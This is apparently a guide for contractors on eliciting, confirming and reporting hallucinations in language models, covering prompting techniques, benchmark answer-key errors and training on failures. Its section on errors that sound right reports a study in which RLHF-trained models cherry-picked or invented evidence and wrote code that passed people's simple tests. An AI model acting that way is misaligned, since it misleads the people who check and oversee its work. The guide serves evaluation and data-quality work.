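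Niimi's study of GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern within a single reference. The more citations a paper had, the more often the model got its title and first author right. Co-authors and journals became reliable only for papers with around 1,000 citations or more, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even then. The accuracy of the year hardly depended on how often the paper was cited. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year typical of the topic instead of recalling the paper's actual year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier studies that also found titles to be the most accurate part of a real reference, and the DOI, a code that identifies the article online, to be the least accurate.

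However, asking for a date doesn't always make a model more likely to invent an answer. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash about invented scientific, medical and legal terms, it failed to abstain on about 14% of questions about dates, a third of its rate for questions about meaning. They suggest that a question with fewer plausible answers leaves less room for invention. Asking for exact details may therefore work best on subjects the model recognises. Quotations should be vulnerable for the same reason as page numbers, but these studies don't measure how often models misquote.

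### Requests for citations

Asking for citations is probably the best-documented way to make a model hallucinate. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, with authors, journal, volume and pages. Only 15 of the 100 references were fully correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but also forbade any explanation, which left it little room to decline.

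Fabricated references are often built from real parts. In another of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 combined the names of some real authors, a real journal and part of a real title into a reference to a marketing article that did not exist. A contractor who recognises one of the names might accept the whole reference.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four academic fields. The share of fabricated references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a rate of 49%, so newer models do not always fabricate less. These figures are slightly too high, because Naser counted a reference as fabricated if it did not closely match an entry in any of three databases. In a check of 75 such references, eight were real.

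When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, no model gave a formal citation. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the hallucination. This is true of false citations, but the result does not show that the uncited answers were accurate.

The subject also affects how often a model makes things up. Naser describes an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less familiar disorders. In another study that Naser cites, more than 80% of references were false when the prompt mentioned a lower-income country.

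Rarity alone does not easily explain these results. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which first linked hallucinations to facts that appear once in the training text, Kalai and Vempala (2023) noted that references to publications usually appear more than once. They therefore saw no statistical reason for the first stage of training to cause models to invent references. But in Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 began to recall references rather than invent them only at about 90 citations, and it reproduced them almost perfectly only above about 1,250. The sample was small, and citations only roughly measure how often a reference appears in the training text, but the result suggests that a fact can appear many times and still be a good target for someone trying to induce a hallucination.

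Web search helps, but how much is disputed. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their references were invalid, and that online search did not consistently improve the results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses cited by ten systems that could search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

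A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that writes long research reports had the highest rate in that study, and cited an average of 113 addresses per report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%. A contractor might therefore have more success asking for a long report with sources than for a single reference, at least with some products. Rao and colleagues also tested three models on questions from 32 fields. About 11% of the addresses cited in theology did not work, compared with 5% in business, though these figures include real pages that had since disappeared.

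### False premises

One way to get a model to make things up is to ask a question with a false premise, such as "Why did Marie Curie refuse her second Nobel Prize?" She accepted it. A "why" question calls for a reason, and a model can supply one more easily than it can reject the question. The best current models will usually detect the mistake when the person is as famous as Curie, as Claude's near-perfect scores on Anthropic's test of made-up concepts suggest.

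A contractor can make a false premise harder to spot by asking about an obscure or invented subject. For example, "What were the main demands of the Dock Hill miners' strike?" is about an event that Jung and Gonen made up. They named such events by combining common patterns from real names, such as "Battle for", with rarer words from other names. Questions about a term's uses or origin produced more false answers than questions about dates and places, probably because they allow a wider range of plausible answers.

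Invented names are quick to write, but the contractor must make sure that they don't already exist. Jung and Gonen discarded any name that appeared in their collection of documents. A later web search still flagged 4.6% of a sample of the remaining names as existing.

### Questions that a supplied document does not answer

A contractor gives the model an article about a vaccine's approval and asks, "According to this article, how many people took part in the trial?" The article gives no number, but the question implies that it does, and the model may supply a figure from memory or make one up. Either counts as a hallucination, even if the figure happens to be correct.

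The nearest recent evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who asked models to support their claims with sources and then read the sources. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search gave a faulty reference for about 6% of its claims, but for 52% of the claims, the source did not support what the model said. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the figures were 7% and 30%. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and claimed that the test covered "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper, the answers to the test's questions must not change over time.

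These models had to find their own sources and often could not open PDF papers. A model given the whole document should do better, so these rates probably overstate how often the vaccine question would lead a model to make something up.

### Several conditions at once

People can lead a model to the wrong answer by describing someone in a way that fits two candidates, then adding a fact that rules out the more famous one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physics professor who helped to shape the modern field but did not devise special relativity. If the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, the answer must be Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because its training text so often mentions him alongside relativity.

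Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and put them to versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek without web search. When the models had to reply with only a name, they chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. The researchers also asked the models separately about the facts needed to choose correctly. Many models that chose the wrong scientist had answered these questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors.

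The study also included 500 everyday questions. One was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance was short, but that would leave the car at home. Gemini got 3.6% of questions of this kind wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu, Tong and colleagues call all these errors hallucinations, but a contractor whose project distinguishes false facts from reasoning mistakes would report the car wash answer as a reasoning mistake.

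In the paper's mathematical account, the model picks whichever association appeared more often in training. The account assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which is a strong assumption, since even the weakest model chose correctly most of the time. The account still makes a useful prediction that errors should be rarer when the training text often discusses the two candidates together. A contractor should therefore look for similar people whom writers seldom compare.

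Outlier recommends a different use of conditions, in which the contractor puts four or five requirements in the prompt and checks whether the model drops one as its answer gets longer. This can reveal failures to follow instructions, but a dropped requirement is a hallucination only if the answer contains a false statement.

### Recent events

Anyone can look up the answer to "What did the Bank of England decide at its latest meeting, and how did each member vote?" But a model's training text ends at some date, so without web search the model can only describe an older meeting, guess or abstain. Events from shortly before that date can also be difficult, because few pages about them existed when the developer collected the text.

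In Naser's study, all ten models fabricated more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Those references were to academic papers, and the pattern may differ for news, especially now that most chatbots can search. Outlier also lists questions that depend on recent news among the most revealing, but gives no figures.

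Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination depends on the project's definition, so the contractor should check the instructions before reporting one.

### Less-resourced languages

The contractor can repeat a question in a language with relatively little text online. For example, they might ask in Scottish Gaelic when Dingwall station opened ("Cuin a dh'fhosgail stèisean Inbhir Pheofharain?"). If the model gives the right year in English and a wrong one in Gaelic, the language is the likely cause. If the model is wrong in both languages, the contractor learns only that the fact is obscure.

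There is little evidence that current models make more errors in Gaelic, though it is plausible, since a fact that many English pages repeat may appear once or never in Gaelic. Jung and Gonen suggest, but did not test, that web searches in languages other than English may return too few results, causing models to decline to answer even about things that exist. If they are right, the technique could produce more unhelpful answers without producing more false ones.

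### Pressure over several turns

A contractor might respond to a correct answer with "Are you sure? My copy of the book says 1874" to see whether the model abandons a true statement because the user objects. Contractors might also keep asking for more detail after the model has made a mistake. The model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation, so it also includes the model's earlier errors.

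Fan and colleagues tested three-turn conversations in which another model wrote the follow-up questions. On legal, medical and research questions, which required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. In programming, hallucinations became less common, because the conversations usually moved from a broad request to a narrow problem. The follow-up questions were natural, and nobody insisted on a falsehood. The results therefore support asking for more detail as a way to induce hallucinations, but they do not show how well current models resist a user who objects.

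Outlier also advises contractors to carry on after the model fails, so they can see whether it recovers. They can ask it to check its answer, and then tell it what it missed.

### How annotators form and test hunches

The contractor still has to guess which technique will work on a particular model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) give an unusually full record of their own team's guesses in a 2022 contest. Teams had to write 100 questions to fool a reading model, which answered questions about a short passage by copying words from it. The model could copy the wrong words but not invent any, so its errors were misreadings rather than the free inventions of a chatbot. The record is useful for seeing how the team worked, but not as a guide to what fools models now.

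The contest software counted 45 of the team's 100 questions as having fooled the model. The team succeeded with all four of its science questions and five of its seven literature questions, but only eight of 23 on sport and six of 16 on history. The team thought that familiarity with a subject helped. They also found it harder to write questions about passages full of names and numbers, which were common in sport and history. There were too few questions on each topic to separate these explanations.

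Practice seemed to help when one person worked alone. The success rate rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and then 61%. Pairs showed no clear improvement, though their members changed between sessions.

The three annotators also rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model. Their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, even though all three had postgraduate training in language or language technology. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought this disagreement might explain why working together took longer. One person needed about 26 minutes for each success, while a pair needed 46 minutes of combined working time. The researchers still recommended working in pairs because it made the task less tedious.

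They also recommended trial runs before data collection begins, so that annotators can form and test ideas about a model's weaknesses. During the work, they found it useful to keep a list of successful strategies. Theirs included asking questions that required reading the whole paragraph, questions about causes and effects, and questions about something that appeared several times. They also tried phrasing questions as a five-year-old would.

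One of the annotators' favourite strategies exploited how the contest scored answers. The software accepted an answer if enough of its words overlapped with the annotators' own, and they believed that training on this measure had taught the model to give short answers. They therefore asked for the "full location" of a television plot. The model replied "South Pacific Ocean", while the annotators' answer was a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. They had understood the model correctly, but its answer counted as a failure largely because of how much detail they chose to require.

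A contractor looking for hallucinations can test a hunch by changing one thing at a time. If a model chooses the wrong scientist, the contractor can ask about the deciding fact alone, as Hu, Tong and colleagues did. A correct answer suggests that the combination of conditions caused the error, while a wrong one suggests that the model doesn't know the fact. In that case, the contractor should look for other facts of the same kind.

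### Real and artificial difficulty

A prompt can make a model fail without exposing a fault that users would encounter. Outlier gives the example "List fifteen mammals that can't swim, in reverse alphabetical order". It calls this difficulty artificial and says developers often train models on such puzzles. It prefers prompts from real situations, such as a doctor choosing between conflicting treatment protocols.

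A company that recruits people to write prompts published this view, without data, on a page advertising its own course. But Romero Diaz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experience. The model was hard to fool, so they often resorted to complicated grammar. One of their questions began, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They warned that such questions were unlikely to occur in real life and suggested that software for this work should include a naturalness score.

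Still, a strange question can reveal an ordinary fault. Hardly anyone will ask about the Dock Hill miners' strike, but people do misremember names, and Jung and Gonen's correlation suggests that models treat invented terms somewhat like rare ones. A contractor can check whether a fault is ordinary by removing the strange part of the question. For example, if a model asked for mammals that can't swim includes one that can, even without the request for reverse alphabetical order, a schoolchild might encounter the same falsehood. If the model only got the order wrong, the contractor has found a sorting error.

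Outlier's realistic prompts can also make hallucinations hard to prove. The question about the doctor with two conflicting protocols may have no single right answer, so nobody can prove that the model's recommendation is false. The contractor would need to ask about a fact within the problem, such as the dose that one protocol specifies. Vague prompts, which Outlier recommends for revealing a model's habits, have the same weakness unless the reply includes a claim the contractor can check.

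### From first probe to confirmed failure

The questions that Kalai and colleagues asked about Adam Kalai in May 2025 show how a contractor could develop a prompt that makes a model fail. The models are now old, but the steps would be the same today. The contractor starts with the idea that a researcher well known in one field, but not to the public, will be a good subject. The first probe asks for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known.

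When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. At least two of these must be wrong, so a contractor can tell that the model is guessing without looking up the date. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. But a contractor who does not know Kalai may find no public record of the date, and the reviewer may not find one either.

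The contractor therefore asks about the same person again, but this time for the title of his dissertation, which a library would record. ChatGPT replied that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year. At least two of the models must be wrong, but the contractor can't tell which from the answers alone.

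Next the contractor finds the dissertation or its catalogue entry, checks that the author is the right Adam Kalai, and compares the details. None of the three answers has the right title or year. A reviewer in a hurry could easily accept ChatGPT's answer, because its year is off by only one and its title sounds right for the field.

Finally, the contractor repeats the question in new conversations to see whether the failure recurs, and tries it with web search on if the project allows. The report to the developer should include the exact prompt and reply, the model's version, whether web search was on, and the catalogue entry that proves the answer false.

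## Checking that an answer is really false

A contractor who reports a hallucination has to show that the model was wrong. The developer can require a source, ask the contractor to quote the exact false words, have a second person answer the question independently, and appoint someone to settle disagreements. Each check makes an item more expensive, but a developer who skips them may pay for reported hallucinations in which the model was right.

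### Sources and marked words

A good source settles the claim directly, as a library record does for a dissertation's title. An ordinary web page is weaker evidence, because its text may have come from a chatbot. For facts that change, the contractor must also check that the source covers the right date.

Proving that something doesn't exist is harder. If the contractor can't find a paper that a model cites, the model may have invented it, or the databases may not include it, as with some of the references that Naser checked. The contractor can only list the places they searched, so that a reviewer can try others.

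A reviewer who knows only that a long biography contains an error may have to check thirty claims to find it. Marking the false words saves that work. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators to mark them in 17,790 answers from six models. The models had to base their answers on passages, news articles or business records in the prompt, so checking them required no outside sources. The annotators highlighted any text that this material contradicted or did not support.

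In one example, the question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. The supplied passage recommended 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures came between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer put the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32. The annotation marks that phrase and quotes the sentence it contradicts, so a reviewer can confirm the error in seconds.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related subjects and earned $25 an hour. Two of them judged each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words to mark. When their markings differed considerably, the answer went to a third review.

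About 43% of the answers contained hallucinations, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed on 51% of answers. The annotators agreed far more often than that. Some of their disagreement over which words to highlight was probably about where a highlight should start and stop. But two annotators can also agree that an answer contains a hallucination when each has found a different error and missed the other's. A developer can therefore trust the overall verdict more than the list of errors.

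Niu and colleagues also counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't mention it but it might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They gave these claims a separate tag so that other developers could apply a different rule. The six models date from 2023, so their hallucination rates are now only of historical interest, but any project that supplies a document still has to decide how to treat unsupported but possibly true claims.

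### Second answers and adjudication

When a question has no supplied document, a developer can ask a second person to answer it without seeing the first answer, as OpenAI did for its SimpleQA test. That person is more likely to find a page that contradicts the first answer, because a reviewer who sees the answer may search for a page that supports it and stop there.

When the two people disagree, the second may be wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests basic abilities such as counting objects, reading text in images and logical deduction. Four people attempted its 315 candidate prompts, which were written to make models fail. They gave 248 wrong answers, and a reviewer attributed 244 of them to the person's own mistake. The other four might have come from a fault in the prompt or the answer key. The reviewer could have been too generous to the prompts, but most of these tasks have answers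 that a careful person can confirm.

When a checker disagrees with the answer key, it helps to have an adjudicator who looks at both answers and the evidence and decides which is right. If a developer discarded every disputed item, a careless checker would remove a lot of good ones. *Humanity's First Exam* used a looser rule and kept prompts that at least three of four people had solved. That rule would not suit questions about obscure facts, which most people cannot answer without research, so a developer would need checkers who know the subject or have time to look it up.

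### Why keeping only failures concentrates wrong answer keys

Even a small share of wrong answer keys can account for many of the failures a developer collects. Suppose a contractor writes 1,000 questions and records the wrong answer for 40 of them. A model answers 90% of the questions correctly, including 36 of the 40 with wrong keys. Those 36 correct answers count as failures, along with the 100 questions the model gets wrong. The developer sees 136 failures, and in 36 of them, or 26%, the model was right.

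If e is the share of keys that are wrong and a is the model's true accuracy, then

share of apparent failures in which the model was right = ea / (ea + 1 − a)

The top of the fraction counts the questions that the model answers correctly but have a wrong key. The bottom adds the questions that the model gets wrong. With the same 4% of wrong keys and a model that is right 98% of the time, the share rises to 66%, because 1,000 questions produce only 20 real failures among about 59 apparent ones. A way of writing questions that worked well with a weak model can therefore produce mostly bad data with a strong one.

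The formula assumes that the model's wrong answers never match the key. On yes-or-no questions, they always match a wrong key, but this raises the share only from 26% to 27%. The formula also assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not the key is wrong, which matters more because contractors and models probably both make more mistakes on hard questions. If the 90% model were right on only half of the 40 questions with wrong keys, and still got 100 questions wrong overall, the share would be 17%.

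Requiring several models to fail makes the problem worse. If three models each have 90% accuracy and make their mistakes independently, all three will appear to fail the 40 questions with wrong keys, as long as none of them repeats the contractor's error. But they will all fail only about one of the 960 questions with correct keys. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they would all fail more than one of the correctly keyed questions.

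In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels two later teams had people recheck. By the more thorough recheck, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then ran classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture, and kept the images they got wrong. Of the images that one older classifier missed, 28% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group missed.

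By these figures, roughly a fifth of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The other mislabelled images were dropped because at least one classifier chose the same wrong label. Test designers would want correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object in which no classifier named anything present, but only 11% of the survivors fit that description. Guo compares strict filters like this to programs that search for label errors, except that designers keep what the filters find instead of throwing it away.

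The effect does not appear in every collection of failures. To build ImageNet-A, people selected the clear pictures from those an older classifier got wrong. A person who labelled a sample of them without seeing the original labels found about 10% of those labels to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The human selection may have removed many of the bad labels. The classifier also chose among 200 kinds of object instead of 1,000, and Guo found that having fewer choices weakens the effect.

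Some projects now include a human check. *SABRE* (2026) describes software that generates questions about images and keeps those that a model gets wrong. Its design requires a person to verify every item kept, because the model's apparent error might come from a badly generated image, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

### What a second checker changes

A second checker can remove many of the false failures and needs to check only the apparent failures. If the model is 98% accurate and 4% of the keys are wrong, 1,000 questions produce about 59 apparent failures. The table shows the result if the checker spots 80% of the false failures but also throws out 5% of the real ones.

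| Model's true accuracy | Real failures | Failures due to a wrong key | Share in which the model was right | Same share after a second checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 28 | 9% | 2% |
| 90% | 100 | 36 | 26% | 7% |
| 98% | 20 | 39 | 66% | 29% |

One checker is probably enough for the weakest model, but for the strongest, more than a quarter of the confirmed failures are still not real failures. A third person who is equally accurate and makes different mistakes would reduce that to about 8%. If everyone consults the same unreliable website, the third person might catch nothing, so it helps to ask the second and third checkers to use different sources, or to choose people with different training.

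A developer can also use the models to decide which answer keys to check first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a study of how well models answer statistics questions. The researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam of 28 questions. According to one key, a study supported neither of two kinds of conclusion, but it did support one of them, a conclusion about the wider population. They found no wrong keys in the other two exams they checked this way, where models failed because the questions were hard or images were missing.

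Reviewers who check only the answers marked wrong will miss any error in the answer key that matches the model's own. This matters little to a developer who is collecting failures, but a test built this way will slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a large test made of hard questions that experts wrote, models filtered and reviewers had little time to check. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI collected the questions from specialists and offered $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors submitted each question to several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. After more than 70,000 attempts, there were about 13,000 questions that the models had failed, and these went to human reviewers. The finished test has 2,500 questions.

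The reviewers were experts, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The filter had also made wrong answer keys much more common among the questions that passed it. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models failed all of those, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 questions, or a little over a fifth. This is only an illustration, because the real error rate is unknown and many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but even careful contributors could have left the reviewers with many wrong keys to find.

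FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the test's chemistry and biology answers in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined 321 text-only questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

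In response, the organisers, Phan and colleagues, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole test and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They reported that the rate would have been 25% with a single reviewer. This could explain part of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's, since a reviewer working alone can mistake a correct but unfamiliar answer for an error. The two audits also measured different things, and an answer based on laboratory experience may conflict with published papers and still be right. Even so, 18% is a high rate for a test on which developers compare models by a few percentage points.

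The organisers invited people to report faulty questions through a bug bounty and also carried out their own audits. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, published a much larger revision in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts then decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged.

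For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a third group of experts chose between or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or nobody available had the necessary knowledge. Some revisions changed only the explanation that came with the answer, or fixed notation that had garbled the question, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers.

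One of the wrong answer keys concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what the acceptance rate should be if the same model does both jobs. The correct answer is exactly 1, meaning that every piece is accepted. The contributor had recorded "less than 1", thinking of the small numerical differences that arise when chips run the calculation in two different ways, so a model that answered correctly appeared to have failed.

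Zhai and colleagues then retested several models on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20% to 50%. Over all the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained about ten points and Claude Opus 4.6 about eight. Many of the answers originally marked wrong were therefore probably correct. The team used models to help check the corrections, which could have biased some of the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give, but people made the final decisions.

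The models' stated confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. On the original versions of the revised questions, GPT-5.2 was often very sure of answers that the key marked wrong. After the corrections, the measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell by more than half. If a model repeats an answer with high confidence and it doesn't match the key, a contractor has reason to check the key again before reporting a hallucination.

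An audit of physics questions gave similar results for newer models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), professors and graduate researchers examined questions in their own fields from six tests. On four, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. For each question, they decided whether the fault lay with the model, the question or answer key, or the program that marked the answer.

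On the three tests drawn from published exercises, they blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. In one of the others, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the marking software compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. A contractor who reports a failure because an automatic grader rejected the answer can likewise label a correct answer false.

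GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on the 202 original physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 79% on the 116 that remained after physicists reviewed only questions it had failed. These scores work out to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the rise comes from leaving questions out. The corrected score may be a little too high, because the physicists could not remove questions that the model had passed by matching a wrong answer key. The original score was still misleadingly low, because they found that most of the failures they examined came from faulty questions or keys.

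Errors in a test's answer key can also spread to other tests before anyone corrects them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which used statistics to find suspicious items, found that this had happened where the designers of newer tests assumed the old answers were correct. It also found pairs of answers where neither was clearly better. The paper suggests that such pairs may be acceptable in training data, where random errors partly cancel out, but not in a test that treats every answer as certain.

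### Errors that sound right

Wrong answer keys make a correct model look wrong. Checkers can also accept a false answer because it sounds right, and a confident tone makes this more likely. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used models to write answers of varying assertiveness, and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of how many factual errors an answer contained. They also found early signs that training on human feedback made models more assertive. If so, contractors who reward a confident tone help produce answers that later contractors will find harder to check.

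Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF could make a model's errors harder to spot. They compared a version of Llama 2 before and after RLHF, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the model's choice was right.

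Each person got the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Nobody could read that much carefully in three minutes, so people had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The false positive rate, which here means the share of the model's wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after. Yet the model didn't get better at choosing the correct answer. With only two options, someone tossing a coin would have accepted half of the wrong answers, so people did only a little better than chance before RLHF and worse than chance afterwards.

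Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, and the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming version, where students had ten minutes to test a program, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the reading task, the trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for its answer and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to run.

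Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this study but found problems in its code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information for the model being trained to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct and could only reward persuasive arguments.

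The critics then corrected these faults for the version with general user preferences. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. Another run used the new model and prompts but kept the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed low, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as the missing text.

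Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They argued that real raters often have no time to read a long document, so a reward model without access to it is a reasonable stand-in for them. They also said that shortening text is common in training software, though they accepted that the leading labs probably have the resources to use full documents. They pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone.

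The critics have the stronger case about the cause, because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document, and the one corrected experiment gave the opposite result. But the critics did not repeat the tests with people, and they agree that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead. Their corrections also don't change the finding that people in the original study, who had the full passages, were persuaded to accept most of the trained model's wrong answers within three minutes.

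Contractors who check answers under a time limit, or outside their own subject, are in much the same position. Requiring a source helps because the contractor has to find the passage that decides the question instead of judging how convincing the argument is. It won't help much if the model supplies the source and the contractor reads only the sentence the model quotes.

### AI critics

Developers also use models to help people find errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To train it, contractors planted subtle errors in working code and, for each error, wrote the comment a careful reviewer would have made on finding it. Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used their judgments in RLHF.

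A contractor who plants an error knows what is wrong and where, which avoids the problem of wrong answer keys. Contractors could plant factual errors too, for example by changing a year in a correct biography. But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make themselves, a weakness Niu and colleagues saw in earlier collections of artificial hallucinations. OpenAI therefore also tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors.

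People who used CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. CriticGPT sometimes reported errors that weren't there, but people working with it did so less often than CriticGPT alone. These results are from 2024 and mostly concern code. A reviewer can check code by running it, but if a critique says a date is wrong, someone still has to look up the date.

False alarms become more of a problem as models improve. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and ten are false. A critic that flags nine of the false claims and 5% of the true ones will flag about 59 in total. A contractor who accepted every flag would report about 50 true claims as hallucinations.

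A second group of models can filter these objections. *One note in three* (2026) examined errors in medical notes written by AI scribes, programs that write up a patient's visit. Models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of three other models then tried to reject each suspected error. An earlier panel confirmed 174 of 466 suspected errors (37%) in 121 notes, while a panel of newer models confirmed three of 48 in six notes. Because the second sample was so small, the newer models may not be the only reason for the difference.

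In the study's larger review, the panel confirmed 18.5% of suspected additions to a note and 6.1% of suspected omissions. The researchers concluded that a suspected error was more likely to be confirmed if reviewers could check it objectively. A low confirmation rate could mean that the first models raised many false alarms, or that the panel dismissed real errors. To find out which, a developer would need people to check a sample of both the rejected and the confirmed errors.

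AI reviewers sometimes miss errors that people catch. When Guo asked two models to check the labels in ImageNet-A, they reported errors in only 4.0% of the images, while the human annotator found errors in 10%.

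## Turning failures into training data

ChatGPT gave a false answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation, which the library's catalogue entry disproves. A developer can train a model on a confirmed hallucination like this in three ways. The developer can have the model imitate a corrected answer, put the false and corrected answers into a preference pair, or keep only the question and its answer key so that a program can mark the model's new attempts.

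### A corrected answer to imitate

A contractor writes the reply that the model should have given, with the real title and the year 2001, and training makes this reply more probable. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the corrected reply, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If the model gave the real title a very low probability, the loss is large and so is the change to the model.

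Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on good examples. The false answer doesn't enter the calculation, and it becomes less likely only as a side effect. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) considers this a serious limitation, because the training never marks the model's own answers as wrong. It also penalizes the model for giving the right answer in different words.

### A preference pair for the reward model

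The reward model gives each answer in a preference pair a score, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it thinks a person is to prefer one to the other. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r_better and r_worse are the two scores, log is the natural logarithm and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the corrected answer scores 1.2 and the false one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the corrected answer is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Training reduces the loss by increasing the difference. When the difference reaches 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05.

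If the rater picks the false answer, the two scores swap places in the formula. The difference becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training then raises the score of the false answer and lowers the score of the true one. The strength of this push is one minus the predicted probability, or 0.69, which is more than twice the 0.31 for a correct judgment.

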